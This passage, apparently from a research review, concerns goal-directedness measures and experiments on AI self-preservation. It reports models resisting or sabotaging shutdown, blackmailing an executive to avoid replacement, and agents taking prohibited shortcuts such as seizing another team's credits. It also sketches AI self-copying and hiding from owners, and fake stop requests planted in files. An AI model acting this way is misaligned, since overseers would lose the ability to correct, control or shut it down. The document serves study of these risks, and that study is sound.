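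A model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes this reply more precise. In the model, a family of copies shares one policy over many generations. In each generation, people reward one of two actions, the same one for every copy, and copies that take the other action leave no descendants. Suppose people reward carrying on with the task in 90 per cent of generations and stopping in the other 10 per cent, the copies can't tell in advance which it will be, and every rewarded copy leaves two descendants. If all the copies always carry on, the family dies out the first time people reward stopping. If each copy carries on with a probability of 0.99, the family grows in the long run by about 25 per cent a generation. With a probability of 0.9, it grows by about 45 per cent, the highest rate possible. A family of AI systems can therefore survive because its members are sometimes willing to stop.

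The reply from usefulness has limits, because developers select for what their graders measure. Suppose that one training session in ten ends early and that the grader gives points only for finished tasks. An agent that keeps its session open will finish more tasks and score higher, so g is positive for resisting interruption, and training for useful results will make resistance more common. This can happen only if the agent sometimes stumbles on a way to keep its session open. Developers can reverse it by deducting enough points for resistance, but only if they notice the problem.

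Selection can also continue after a company releases a model. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which patterns of behaviour spread through the economy because they are good at gaining influence. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that the result still depends on the motives systems have when companies first deploy them. A sprinter who badly wants a gold medal may still not poison the other runners, even if she could get away with it. Selection for influence might similarly favour systems that seek it only in ways their users would accept, at least where users can see what the systems are doing.

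Drexler's comparison holds as long as people decide which systems get copied. If an AI system could copy itself onto computers that its owners don't control, and earn or steal enough to keep them running, its spread would no longer depend on whether anyone found it useful. Copies that hid well would outlast copies that stopped on request, whatever goals the original system had. People would have to find every copy to end this process, which a single such system could start.

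## Tests that measure goal-directedness in AI systems

Researchers can use arguments about training and demand to predict what kind of AI systems people will build. They can also examine existing systems, and several groups have tried to quantify how goal-directed a system is. Their tests measure different properties, so a system can score highly on one and poorly on another.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

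MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, turns the predictive sense into a formula. It compares predictions that assume a system pursues a particular goal with predictions that assume it chooses at random. The more the goal improves the predictions, the higher the score.

The running example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese either to its left or to its right. "The mouse wants the cheese" doesn't yet predict anything precise, because the mouse might be good or bad at getting what it wants. The measure therefore considers a whole range of imaginary mice, from hopeless to perfect. At each level of success it takes the mouse whose behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid building in further assumptions. This mouse takes action *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected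 utility of *d* in *s*). A β of zero gives random behaviour, and a very large β gives nearly perfect behaviour. The score uses whichever β predicts the real mouse best:

MEG(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E[log₂ π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*)]

Here π is the real mouse's policy, π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) is the probability that the imaginary mouse would do what the real one did, *n* is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the real mouse's behaviour.

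If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1. The first term is log₂ 1 = 0 and the second is log₂ ½ = −1, so the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 75 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.75. The first term averages 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25, or about −0.81, and the second is still −1, so the score is about 0.19 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

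A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative and consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. Scores add up over decisions, so 20 perfect choices between two actions earn 20 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a longer task can provide more evidence. A coding agent could therefore outscore a thermostat just by making more decisions.

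If nobody knows what the goal might be, a tester can search through many utility functions and report the best score. This brings back the problem of the twitching robot, because every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the functions may depend on the system's own actions. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so scoring it on that text would be pointless.

Even if the functions cover only effects on the world, the search may not find the goal the system was built for. In a small experiment, an agent moved on a grid with a cliff along one edge and between one and four goal squares. As the number of goal squares grew, a perfect agent scored lower for the official goal, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. The search over other functions still gave the agent a high score, because it always went to the nearest goal square, which looked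 like a narrower and more demanding goal.

According to one of the paper's theorems, a system whose decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. A system that works towards next week's results must therefore also appear goal-directed about tomorrow's state. This would help a tester who can't wait a week, but it also means the score can't distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. The theorem doesn't imply that the coffee robot would score highly for staying switched on, because the intermediate state has to carry all of the robot's influence on the coffee, and being on is only part of that state.

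The score's main weakness for our purposes is that it describes behaviour only in the situations the tester has tried. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. If nobody reached for the off switch during the test, a high score for delivering coffee does not show what the robot would do if someone did. The measure is also hard to compute for large problems, and the published experiments used only small grids.

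### Willingness and ability

A mouse might miss the cheese a quarter of the time because it has a poor sense of smell, or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it like this:

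GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15.0 cm high on average. A model that could build a 16.8 cm tower if it used all its skill, but builds a 16.2 cm one, scores 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A less skilled model that could only reach 16.2 cm, and did, would score 1.

The difficult part is working out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into steps, tested the model on each step alone, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every step equally well there. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were typically off by about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The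 simulation applied the errors from that test to the blocks in the main task and picked the two that then looked tallest.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The last task added the unreliable measurements to all of this.

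Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built poor towers.

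The scores differed from performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers on request, but it did no better than the other models when building was part of a longer task. It therefore scored lower than some less capable models that used more of their skill.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, except for the Gemini models, on a test of persistence in which a tower of 15 blocks kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but still much worse than its abilities allowed.

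A low score could have other causes. Models sometimes do worse just because a conversation is long, so the researchers also gave the Gemini models the steps one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, which means length wasn't the full explanation. A competing goal is harder to rule out. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, and a model with the goal of finishing promptly has a reason not to measure a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal in the prompt. The models they tested are also well out of date, and METR's time horizons suggest that current agents persist for much longer.

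A score of 1 means that a model does as well as a maximiser with the same skills would, so the score measures goal-directedness in the maximising sense, adjusted for ability. Other researchers count ability itself as goal-directedness. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, uses "goal-directed behavior" to mean the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. By that definition, GPT-4o's skill at building towers counts towards its goal-directedness even when the model doesn't use that skill.

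Willingness seems more relevant to self-preservation. A system that could disable its off switch but tends to leave jobs half done is less worrying than one that uses every skill it has. But the score covers only the skills the tester thought to include. A model could apply all its skills to stacking blocks and still do nothing about an off switch, because it never considers the switch or thinks it should leave it alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require this kind of partial goal-directedness, in which the end doesn't justify every means.

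### Looking for plans inside a model

Neither of these scores depends on how a system makes its choices, which is what matters for the planning sense of "goal-directed". Arghal and colleagues looked at both behaviour and internal activity in their maze experiment with GPT-OSS-20B.

They first compared the model's moves with the shortest route to the goal. The mazes ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to densely walled. They used ten mazes of each kind and ran the model ten times in each. About 97 per cent of moves were optimal in the smallest mazes, compared with 79 per cent in the largest. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was evidently responding to the structure of the problem and not just to a familiar layout.

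This result is harder to interpret because the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. In a further test, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when the same maze had no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its moves fit both a second, weaker goal of collecting keys and a habit that the instructions don't fully suppress.

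The best probe of the model's internals correctly identified the contents of roughly 70 per cent of the squares. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but it was worse at identifying walls. A simpler probe was much less accurate, which suggests that the model stores its map of the maze in a complicated form. After the model had reasoned in text, the map was harder to recover, but the probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent before the reasoning.

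The probe was less accurate on longer plans. Before the model began reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right about 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a guesser who knew only that paths often continue in a straight line could also beat that rate.

The recovered map can also be used to check whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it represented the maze. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map, so the model may often have been choosing sensibly based on an inaccurate map. Some of these matches must be luck, since an open maze often has more than one good move. In the densest mazes, which have only one route to the goal, the figure fell to 37 per cent.

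To test whether the model uses the map, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with its activity on a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the description is close to showing the model a different maze, so the result is weak evidence that the map guides its choices.

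The experiment partly supports the claim that the model is goal-directed in the planning sense. The model holds the kind of information a planner needs, but it is less clear that the model chooses moves because of where they lead. The maze also has no off switch, so a planner in it would have no shutdown to reason about.

### Preferences that grow more consistent

The best-known evidence of goal-directedness in the maximising sense comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, so they could express a model's preference as a percentage.

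They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce these percentages. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the system should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the rest, a single ranking describes the system's preferences well.

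The fit improved steadily as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also counted preference cycles like the one over coffee, tea and cocoa. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them less than 1 per cent of the time. The larger models also gave gambles values closer to the average value of their possible results, which is the value required by the expected utility theorem.

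Answering "A" or "B" is very different from acting on a preference, so the researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far more than chance if there are many paintings, but a strict maximiser would choose that option every time.

Some of the preferences concerned the models themselves. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to give low utility to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, especially the strong ones. If models acted on this tendency, that would be goal preservation, but Mazeika and colleagues note that their results don't show current models actively resisting such changes.

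Later work has mostly confirmed this consistency. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between tasks they had reason to think were real, and also found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. It cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models responded to the economic content of their options as textbook rational agents would, but were also influenced by irrelevant features such as an option's position on the list. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already warned of a similar problem in tests of models' cultural values, where researchers often fail to check that the result isn't a product of the test's design. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes the effect of position from the ranking, but position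 can still influence the model when it has to act, because it will then see its options in only one order.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences motivate anything. They first replicated the consistency in seven models, where the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each would fund.

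The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Urging the models to do well produced entries that won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models weren't already doing their best, and the judges could tell good work from bad.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that preferences motivate behaviour. I think the warning is right, but the experiment doesn't show that models are indifferent to consequences. Entries were worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and they won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. Earlier research that they cite found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. A good translator may work equally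 hard for every client and still have strong views about which clients to accept. Preferences might affect what a model chooses to do in the same way, without affecting how well it does it. An agent deciding whether to allow its own shutdown is choosing what to do, so we can't infer its decision from the null result on effort.

### Errors that grow more scattered

A few months before Zhou and Ackerman's paper, another study seemed to point away from goals altogether. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its error into two parts:

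error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose answers are scattered but right on average.

The tests included questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, as well as software repairs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since overtaken. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same problem were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as many succeeded, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain the pattern. Sonnet 4 gave a different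 response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps.

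Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They argue partly that very few possible AI systems act as optimisers, so producing one should take considerable effort. But training doesn't pick a system at random, which is also a weakness in the argument that deceptive models outnumber honest ones. Developers are also making that effort, because customers want agents that finish tasks.

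Critics object to the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper and the publicity around it equivocate between a narrow technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. A simple case bears this out. Suppose that a coding agent either passes a test, which counts as 1, or fails it, which counts as 0, and that the correct result is 1:

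| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| **50%** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| **95%** | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

With a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises as the agent gets better. This doesn't account for the result for longer attempts, where success rates hardly differed. The measure also doesn't depend on why the agent fails. If an agent failed in 5 per cent of runs because it had carefully sabotaged the work to serve some goal of its own, its error-incoherence would still be 95 per cent. A high share of variance is therefore compatible with occasional goal-directed misbehaviour.

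Other critics focus on the inference from the results. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would predict the same results, so the experiments can't establish a conclusion about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that it combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. RobertM adds that the hot mess paper's claims about future alignment would be unjustified even if the results had gone the other way. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded more or less what people wanted. They say that bias could come to dominate as models improve where the training objective is wrong, which is the case that the argument about existential risk concerns.

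### How both findings can hold

The findings that preferences become more consistent and that errors become more scattered can both be true, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many short answers, which removes most of the variation between runs, while Hägele and colleagues measured that variation.

Suppose a model prefers finishing a task to stopping and picks its preferred option 80 per cent of the time. If all its preferences are like this, its average choices can form a ranking with no cycles. But if a job requires ten such choices in a row, each independent, the model will follow its ranking in all ten only 0.8<sup>10</sup> of the time, or about 11 per cent. The model therefore has coherent preferences in the first study's sense but behaves erratically over long tasks in the second's.

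Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a model's error falls from 40 to 10, with bias² falling from 30 to 4 and variance from 10 to 6, the share due to variance rises from 25 to 60 per cent, although the model has become both less erratic and more accurate. This may answer a commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, who couldn't see how agents could be getting less coherent while the industry was racing to make them stay coherent for longer.

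Neither finding settles the argument about survival. A consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't show that a system will plan to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest, and erratic behaviour doesn't guarantee safety. If each of 1,000 copies of an agent had a 1 per cent chance of resisting shutdown, about ten would resist, even though the average copy would look obedient.

### Whether goals are there to measure

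All of these studies assume that goal-directedness can be measured. Rajcic and Søgaard think that no measure of it can be objective, and they test the assumption with variations on the example of the mouse and the cheese.

One example is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does could lead to cheese, so searching hard for it is no better than walking at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse a score of 0, which they take to mean that a system can't be goal-directed about something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score available in this maze, so one could equally say that every possible mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. The same thing happens if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Everitt and colleagues' formula doesn't help here,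 although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might. The actual, random and best possible results are all the same, so the formula divides zero by zero.

These cases show that a score of 0 can't prove that a goal is absent. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, saying that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. For example, a hungry mouse in an empty maze may well want cheese, and we could find out by putting some in the maze.

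How finely to specify a goal is a harder problem. A high score for a broad goal doesn't rule out the narrower versions, just as the mouse might want any piece of cheese or one particular piece. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the mouse may not represent cheese at all. It might have learned to look for something yellow, in which case cheese is its goal partly because the yellow things around it happen to be cheese.

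They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They attribute this to networks being able to store the same goal in very many ways, which leaves no common pattern to find. This is a fair reason not to expect a universal goal detector, but it is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who read the activity of a single network while it worked and compared it with a maze whose layout they knew.

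The usual formulas also treat everything except the agent as a fixed background. If two mice race for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a practical limitation as well as a philosophical one, because AI agents increasingly work alongside people and other agents.

The natural reply is that the measures were never meant to find a goal without an observer's help. *The Veto Variable* argues that MacDermott and colleagues' measure makes the interpretation explicit, because a tester must write down a candidate goal before calculating anything. Two people who disagree about what the mouse wants can score both candidate goals on the same behaviour. Suppose the mouse now has cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and goes to the cheddar 75 per cent of the time. "It wants cheddar" scores 0.19 bits, and "it wants any cheese"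 scores 0, because that goal gives no reason to prefer either side. Once the observer has chosen the candidate goals, the mouse's behaviour determines their scores.

With this reply, *The Veto Variable* concedes that a high score shows only that some goal fits the behaviour, not that this goal is the system's own. Rajcic and Søgaard wanted their opponents to concede this, and they don't object to people using such measures as tools, provided that they state their assumptions. The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "objective".

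A tester who wants to know whether an agent would protect itself has to score both "finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone says stop" in a situation where the two goals lead to different choices. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly suggest studying AI systems in realistic simulations, where researchers can see what a system does without first deciding what its goals are.

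## Experiments on self-preservation in language models

Researchers have put AI agents in many situations where someone is about to switch them off, replace them or restrict them. Some comply and some interfere. Interference supports the second premise only if the agent interfered because shutdown would set back one of its goals, but a language model might interfere for several other reasons.

### Rival explanations

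Suppose an agent is marking exam papers. It reads a notice that its computer will shut down at five o'clock, and it prevents the shutdown.

The agent may have reasoned that it had to survive to finish its task, as Russell's coffee robot does. Chin reads the published experiments this way and stresses that the behaviour requires no survival instinct. The agent would then be goal-directed in the planning sense, but its goal would be to mark the papers rather than to survive.

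Language models may also protect themselves because they imitate people, who usually try to stay alive and whose writing makes up much of what the models learn from. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) argues that self-preservation in current models is most likely a statistical pattern inherited from this text, rather than something the models work out for themselves as a way to serve their goals. An imitator could still be goal-directed in the predictive sense, since "it wants to survive" would predict what it does. But it would protect itself whether or not it had any papers left to mark.

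The agent may also have misunderstood its instructions. If someone told it to mark every paper and to accept shutdown, without saying which mattered more, it may have guessed wrong. Or it may have been playing a role, because the situation looked like a story or a puzzle in which a clever machine is supposed to escape.

These explanations differ over what should make the behaviour rarer:

| Explanation | What should make the behaviour rarer |
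|---|---|
| **Reasoning from the task** | letting the agent finish first, or cancelling the task |
| **Imitation** | training on texts in which machines accept shutdown |
| **Unclear instructions** | saying which instruction comes first |
| **Playing a role** | making the situation look like ordinary work |

An agent may resist shutdown for more than one reason. It might learn from stories that machines resist shutdown, and then reason that resisting would help it complete its marking task.

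There is some direct evidence that training on text can instil the behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short exchanges that treated a model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one exchange, a user asks the model whether it is alive, and it replies that it isn't biologically alive but explains why its continued operation matters. The trained models then argued for their own continuation in new situations, such as working at a university help desk during a change of account systems. This shows that a small amount of such text is enough, but not that ordinary training data has the same effect.

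Training text can also make models less likely to resist being switched off. Anthropic ran a test in which models could blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. Chin reports that the company reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. This fits the explanation that models imitate the AI described in their training text, but the training may instead have given Claude values that outweighed its reasons to resist.

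Some tests encourage role-play. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu et al., 2026) uses a prompt that presents a "scenario simulation" and offers the model two choices. The model must then give both the superficial thoughts it would show to users and the true inner thoughts that nobody will ever know. A model that describes a secret wish to survive may only be producing the hidden thoughts that the prompt requires.

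### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid both role-play and unclear instructions. They gave agents realistic computer work, with policy documents, logs and tools. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the prompt never mentioned and the policy usually prohibited. The agents had to:

- check a ledger
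- keep a cloud service within its budget
- submit a computing job before a deadline
- continue a software rollout during maintenance
- save the progress of a training run before a cost control ended it
- submit analyses before the computer they were using went out of service
- answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift.

Only some of these tasks concern survival. The analysis task comes closest, because its shortcut included interfering with the computer's shutdown. In the training task, the training run would end but the agent would not. The shortcut in the support task was to leave hidden notes for future sessions, which is a kind of continuity. The other shortcuts involved using money or an account without permission, or overriding a maintenance control. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues call all of these shortcuts instrumentally convergent behaviour for brevity, but say that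 some may not strictly fall under the instrumental convergence thesis.

Ten models each attempted the seven tasks three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the computer to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. After two corrections by hand, the results showed that agents had taken it in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3 per cent of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. The budget, rollout and analyses tasks accounted for 84.9 per cent of the 86.

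Each condition changes one thing, so comparing two conditions shows how much that thing matters. Some of these counts follow from the published total and differences:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline: shortcut prohibited, official route open** | 4 | – |
| **Agent under observation** | 6 | observation (against baseline) |
| **Vague policy** | 14 | clarity of instructions (against baseline) |
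| **Success described as critical** | 4 | stakes (against baseline) |
| **Critical, with an existential threat** | 3 | the threat (against critical) |
| **Shortcut permitted and useful** | 17 | permission (against baseline) |
| **Shortcut permitted but useless** | 1 | usefulness (against permitted and useful) |
| **Shortcut prohibited, official route blocked** | 37 | necessity (against baseline) |

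Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the share of runs with a shortcut from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. In one such case, the platform team was still 500 credits short after every approved step. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Most runs in this condition were closer to GPT-5.5's, with 173 of 210 involving no shortcut.

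The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is better controlled, because the agents had permission in both conditions. They took 17 useful shortcuts and only one useless one. An agent trying to finish its task would have a reason to prefer the useful ones, but habit or play-acting wouldn't easily explain the difference.

The threat to the agent's existence had no visible effect. This is only weak evidence against a strong desire to survive, because there were very few cases in either condition and taking another team's credits wouldn't obviously save the agent.

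Three models then reviewed the transcripts of all 86 cases, using the agents' actions and ordinary text but not their private reasoning. They confirmed that the agent had taken a shortcut towards its task in 83. In 74 of the 83 it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had already opened a document that set out the policy or its limits. The other three cases all came from the task with the analyses, the one closest to self-preservation. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official procedure and declined to interfere with the shutdown, but the scoring program had apparently counted a command for reading files as an attempt to change them.

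Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that usefulness plays a part in the behaviour, but they don't claim to explain it fully. They recorded actions, and an agent's written reasons may not be its real ones. An agent might also role-play even when nothing in the prompt leads it to, or suspect a test without writing that it does. Only 11 transcripts clearly showed such a suspicion, and the agent took no shortcut in ten of those. In the blocked condition, the researchers had to close the official route and leave the agent some way round it to make the shortcut necessary, so the 15.7 points may not carry over to other tasks.

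They also repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck, so the pressure to finish was not very strong. The results suggest that these agents are goal-directed in the predictive sense, with the assigned task as the goal, and perhaps in the planning sense, but provide little evidence about self-preservation.

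### Shutdown during a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether 13 models would resist being shut down. They gave the models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in between 88 and 95 per cent of runs. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its work. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

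Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, looked for the cause in a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as a failure unless the model complied immediately, even if it only looked around first. The model complied in 7 per cent of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when it was told to allow it. When they made clear that this instruction took priority and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, and it did so again in another 1,000 when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs.

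They also moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time, even with the original instructions. The coffee robot argument predicts this, because a robot that has delivered its coffee has no further reason to avoid shutdown. The result is harder to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, since shutdown after the test is just as final as shutdown during it.

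The model's private reasoning suggested another explanation. In a third of the failures in the original set-up, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the first instruction to comply, failures were much rarer, but 89 per cent of them included this reasoning. One participant in the discussion of the article compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the real puzzle was to take the key and keep playing.

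Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the instructions were ambiguous and that this set-up is too noisy to reveal a mild preference for survival. They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Even in their own test, zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

Their result doesn't fully distinguish resistance caused by unclear instructions from resistance caused by reasoning about the task. Telling a model that shutdown comes first clears up a misunderstanding, but it also gives the model a stronger reason to comply. In the earlier example, the agent with a task worth 10 prevents shutdown only if it values compliance at less than 3. An instruction that raised that value to 4 would make the agent comply, even if it had understood the situation from the start.

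This became the main dispute in the discussion. A defender of the article distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the task the model has just received. In the general kind, training has made the model try to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The defender thought that the experiment was evidence only of the narrow kind, which developers could control by telling the model what takes priority. A critic replied that the theory predicts the narrow kind, and that a model without any lasting goal will still keep resisting if it works out in every new task that survival is useful. The critic added that nobody can write instructions in advance against every harmful shortcut.

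A system can resist shutdown without having a lasting goal. For example, a robot that fetches coffee and gets a new errand every morning might resist being switched off before it finishes the current errand. But such a system is easier to correct between tasks than one that is always trying to survive.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter's study that future AI systems will resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe. The models weren't causing significant harm, so the study doesn't show what they would do if they were. It was also a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4, and the results for the other 12 models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Finally, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance in the models they tested by making the instructions even clearer.

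Schlatter's team never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive, and they agree that it comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But they point out that putting shutdown first didn't eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They also found the effect in roughly the second set-up they tried, so they didn't have to search through hundreds of prompts for a striking result. Thorstad's point about Grok 4 holds only when the models have instructions to comply. Without those instructions, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

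### Stop requests during coding

A later study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses the complaint about a single task by inserting stop requests into recordings of coding work and asking seven models to continue from there. It tested each model on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six kinds of request inserted at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. An agent could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its real operator.

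The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on one collection of programming problems, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent. These rates are far below Schlatter's, but Biyani and colleagues tested newer models, and their agents could verify the request.

The signature seems to matter a great deal. In runs without it, Claude Fable 5's rate on the second collection rose from 0 to 23 per cent, and Qwen's rose to 47.5 per cent. Some of this resistance is reasonable, because an impostor can easily switch off a model that obeys every stop request. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read during their work, and the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Qwen stopped for none.

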